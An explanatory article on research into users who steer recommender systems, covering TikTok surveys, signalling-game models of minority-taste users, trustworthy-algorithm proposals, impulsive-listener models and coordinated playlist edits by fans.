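The experiment also gave participants only ten minutes with an unfamiliar player, whereas people may use TikTok for years. Users of real platforms have to guess what the algorithm counts, and the experiment did not test whether steering gets anyone better recommendations. It does suggest a problem with A/B tests, since a rise in likes under a new algorithm could mean that users enjoy its choices more or that they are working harder to correct them.

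### Why minorities have more to prove

Steering can burden some users more than others. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60 percent said they did something to influence their feeds. The most common methods were watching what they wanted to see more of (21 percent) and giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows (17 percent). Around 30 percent said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. The sample was small and older than TikTok's usual audience.

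The survey also asked which of several videos people would watch if they wanted more sport in their feeds. Most picked beard trimming in one question and weight loss in another. To explain their answers, more than half cited what men and women traditionally watch. Users who steer this way give the platform a more stereotyped picture of themselves than their real tastes would.

Haupt and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which one side's actions reveal something the other side doesn't know. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. New users then choose what to watch from a mixture of videos, and the platform uses the record of their choices to decide what to show them afterwards. The platform and its users have the same goal in this model, so any loss comes from the difficulty of communicating tastes through clicks.

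A small example shows why users with less common tastes face a harder choice. Suppose 60 percent of users are football fans and 40 percent are chess fans. The platform shows each newcomer one random video about football, chess or comedy, and then gives them a feed of either football or chess. A comedy video is worth 1 to anyone who watches it, and a feed that matches a user's taste is worth 10. A newcomer's response to a football or chess video reveals their taste. The table shows what happens to those who get comedy.

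| What chess fans do | What the platform concludes | Chess fan's total | Football fan's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch comedy | Everyone is probably a football fan | 1 | 11 |
| Skip comedy | Those who skip are chess fans | 10 | 11 |

Once chess fans skip comedy, each of them has to keep skipping it, because anyone who watched it would be shown football instead of chess. Football fans don't have to give anything up, since the platform already assumes by default that a user prefers football. In an example that Haupt and colleagues analyse, the smaller group also stops watching mainstream content that everyone likes, while the larger group behaves naturally. Users with rare tastes may also watch poor videos on their own subject to show the platform what they like. Several survey respondents said they did something like this.

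If everyone likes mainstream content almost as much as their favourite subject, the platform could avoid the problem by recommending only mainstream content. But it would have to know users' real tastes to see this, and users are distorting its records of those tastes.

Haupt and colleagues also argue that distortion harms other members of the same group, because the platform comes to expect exaggerated behaviour and may fail to recognise members who act naturally. But distortion can also help other members. In the comedy example, skipping comedy identifies a user as a chess fan only because other chess fans skip it too.

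### Three ways to reduce the distortion

Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform that accounts for steering can serve users at least as well as one that takes clicks at face value. But the platform would need data unaffected by steering on users' tastes to work out the best rule, and few platforms have much of this data. The researchers therefore suggest changes that require less knowledge.

One remedy is for the platform to treat minority groups of users, such as chess fans, as larger than they appear in the data. If it gave chess feeds to people who watched comedy, chess fans could enjoy comedy and still get the right feed. But football fans who watched comedy would also get chess, or would have to skip comedy to get football. Haupt and colleagues accept that this approach may lower total welfare.

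The platform could also promise to ignore how people respond to certain videos, as if it automatically turned on a private mode. Chess fans could then watch comedy freely, but the platform would learn nothing from it. In the example, chess fans who had seen only comedy would get a football feed, leaving them with 1 instead of 10. The promise does less harm if the platform shows newcomers enough videos that most chess fans get a chance to respond to chess.

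The last proposal is to change what newcomers see. Replacing comedy with chess in the example would immediately show which group each newcomer belongs to, though football fans would get nothing from that first video. Ideally, newcomers would see videos that people enjoy and that distinguish one group from another. These aims often conflict, because the system learns little about a newcomer from a video that everyone likes.

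Likes, follows and "not interested" buttons partly free users from having to steer their feeds through what they watch. A chess fan who can only signal their preferences by watching or skipping must choose between enjoying a comedy and getting a good feed. With a separate button, they can watch the comedy and still tell the platform that they want chess.

### When steering helps a platform and when it misleads it

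A platform may benefit when users correct its mistakes. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a film service that earns money from clicks and recognises only three kinds of user: horror fans, comedy fans and people who watch both. The service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies.

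If the user clicks on every film they like, the service infers that they watch both horror and comedy and recommends the two equally. The user then likes and clicks on 50 of every 100 recommendations. If they ignore the two good comedies, the service classifies them as a horror fan and recommends almost only horror, so they like and click on about 80 of every 100. The user misses two comedies but gets a much better feed, and the service gets more clicks.

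Cen and colleagues prove that steering never harms a platform that earns money this way and keeps the same algorithm. More generally, steering helps the platform when the platform and the user want similar enough things. By clicking selectively, the user gives the platform information that its three categories cannot express.

The same clicks become misleading when the platform considers a change. Suppose it wants to remove films that it has flagged as toxic. These include nine of the horror films, including all eight that the user likes, and the eight comedies that the user dislikes. The user has not clicked on any comedies, so the platform expects to lose nearly all their clicks. But the user would start clicking on the two remaining comedies, the platform would reclassify them as a comedy fan, and almost every recommendation would get a click. The platform might therefore reject a change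 that would have suited both it and the user.

The platform cannot solve this simply by using a more detailed model of its users. Cen and colleagues prove that large errors remain possible even if the model can describe almost any pattern of clicks and the new algorithm is very close to the old one. A small change to the algorithm may make a different way of steering worthwhile, and the user's behaviour then changes abruptly. A more detailed model can even lower the platform's earnings. For example, if the platform added a category that matched the horror fan's selective clicks more closely but came with a worse feed, the fan would have to steer some other way.

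Platforms sometimes look for signals that users do not think to control, such as how fast they scroll. This works only until users find out. Cen and colleagues propose that platforms aim for a "trustworthy" algorithm, which gives users no reason to steer and guarantees them a minimum average payoff. One method they suggest is letting people choose between several algorithms. For example, a user who could pick a horror feed from a menu would have no reason to avoid good comedies.

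### How much planning users really do

Boutilier and colleagues, who study recommenders at Google, expect users mostly to choose whatever they like best. They write that strategic behaviour, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited".

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as strategic. Boutilier and colleagues discuss a listener who picks a song they don't especially want because they expect it to bring better songs by the same artist. They regard this as planning, like taking a longer road to avoid traffic, if the listener thinks the algorithm is fixed or serves the listener's interests. They would call it strategic only if the listener were trying to outwit a platform that was promoting something for its own reasons. By that standard, most of the behaviour in the music experiment was not strategic. Under either definition, a platform that treats the click as a sign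 of taste is wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how common and how sophisticated such planning is. The surveys and the experiment count against Boutilier and colleagues' doubts that it is common, though none of these studies measured steering on a real platform. Their doubts about sophistication are harder to dismiss. The models of Haupt and colleagues and of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry assume that users know the platform's rule and work out the best response to it. Real users have to guess, like the TikTok user in the survey who described clicking on a topic, leaving, clicking again and then searching for it, without knowing whether this did any good. Such guesses could distort the platform's data without bringing the user the better feed that the models predict.

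Boutilier and colleagues also expect users to steer less if they can state their preferences directly and platforms explain their recommendations in return. This agrees with what Haupt and colleagues say about explicit feedback.

### When the wrong item is the tempting one

In the work described so far, users know what they want and can act on it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who find it hard to stop. They decide deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The platform's objective is to keep them as long as possible.

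Suppose someone wants calm music while they work but finds their favourite singer hard to switch off. A calm playlist is worth 10 to them and keeps them listening for five songs. The singer's playlist is worth 9, because it distracts them, but keeps them listening for ten. If many other users do want the singer, the platform will recommend the singer by default. To get the calm playlist recommended instead, this listener has to accept the singer's playlist less than half the time, so that the calm one brings the platform more listening time.

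Turning the singer down costs the listener 9 now and gains them 1 on every later recommendation, once the platform has learned. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Let γ be the weight a user gives to the next recommendation compared with the current one. Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is better than always accepting the singer if

γ × 10/(1 − γ) > 9/(1 − γ),

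so γ must be above 0.9. Shirali converts this into a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations that the user takes into account. In general, the horizon must be longer than

r(calm) ÷ (r(calm) − r(singer)),

where r is the value of each playlist. In the example, this is 10/(10 − 9) = 10 recommendations. If the singer were worth only 5, it would be 2. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the two options are close in value, which is also when each wrong recommendation costs them least.

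A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the platform never learns that they would prefer something else. They lose only 1 per recommendation, but the loss recurs with each one. A listener who looks further ahead turns the singer down, taking a one-time loss so that the platform learns what they prefer.

Shirali finds that a small nuisance can reduce what users give up while teaching the platform their preferences. Suppose the player has a button that only records disapproval, and the effort of pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. People who want the singer have no reason to press it, so the platform can tell what kind of user someone is when they do. The listener can then accept the singer about half the time and also press the button. While the platform learns, their average payoff is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 instead of zero, and the horizon they need falls from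 ten recommendations to six.

No experiment has tested the model. It makes the generous assumptions that users know what is good for them and can stick to a plan, and that the platform already knows how each type of user behaves. In the game of Haupt and colleagues, the platform tries to give users what they want but sometimes misjudges what that is. Shirali's platform would keep recommending the singer even to someone whose preferences it knew perfectly, if that kept them listening longer.

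### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Boutilier and colleagues expect that strategic users will often be trying to help a favourite provider. One listener has little influence on what the algorithm learns about a song, but a group of fans can change it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes how fans can do this with real playlists instead of the fake accounts that shills use.

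Music services suggest songs to add to a playlist, using software trained on users' playlists. To influence these suggestions, fans each add the same new song to one of their existing playlists and change nothing else. The song's position matters because the software learns which songs tend to follow which others.

Suppose a little-known song appears in only two playlists, and a fan owns one of them. If the fan puts a new song straight after it, the new song makes up half of the data on what follows the little-known one. Putting the new song after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists would have almost no effect. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so fans have many such opportunities. The software also treats similar playlists alike, so what it learns from one can carry over to others.

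Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this on a model that the streaming service Deezer has used for all its users. They trained it on a million playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017, and randomly assigned some of these to an imaginary group of fans. The table gives the number of recommendations their results imply per 10,000 other playlists.

| Playlists the fans change | New song at a random position | New song after the rarest song |
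|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 0 | 46 |
| About 1,000 | 34 | 164 |
| About 2,000 | 86 | 215 |

At its most effective, the method got the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared in the same number of playlists. Always putting the song in the same place, such as first or fifth, had almost no effect. A service recommends only the songs with the highest scores for a playlist, so a song that scores fairly well everywhere may never be recommended.

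Larger groups did better with another method, putting the new song just before a popular one. The fans' playlists then give the software many similar examples where the new song comes next, enough to push it into the top few recommendations. With 20,000 playlists, this got the song recommended for about one in five of other users' playlists. An equally common ordinary song would reach about one in 28.

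The second method requires only that fans pool information about their own playlists, but finding the rarest songs requires knowing what is in everyone else's. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner showed that public information can largely substitute for this knowledge. They used each song's total Spotify streams as of 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A group with 10,000 playlists still got over 85 percent of the effect it would have had with full information, and a group with 1,000 got about half.

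The new artist gains, and the losses seem to be small and widely spread. The new song displaced songs at every level of popularity, with no sign that any particular artist suffered much. Even when fans controlled more than 3 percent of all playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the new song's recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted. The fans' own recommendations did not get worse. New artists have reason to look for such methods, since in this data 10 percent of artists received 80 percent of recommendations.

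These figures count a recommended song as relevant if it appears in a part of the playlist that the researchers had hidden from the software. They do not measure whether anyone would have enjoyed the new song. Its extra exposure depended on where fans put it and would have been the same for a bad song. The test also used a retrained copy of the model, so it does not show how a streaming service or its listeners would react.

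Stars could also use the method, and they have more fans to organise than struggling artists do. A company that owned thousands of playlists could sell the same service without any fans. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge both risks. A platform could try to block songs that spread in this way, but real fans and hired ones would leave much the same traces in its data. If many groups used the method at once, they would compete for the same few places at the top of each list. The experiment had only one group, so it did not test this.
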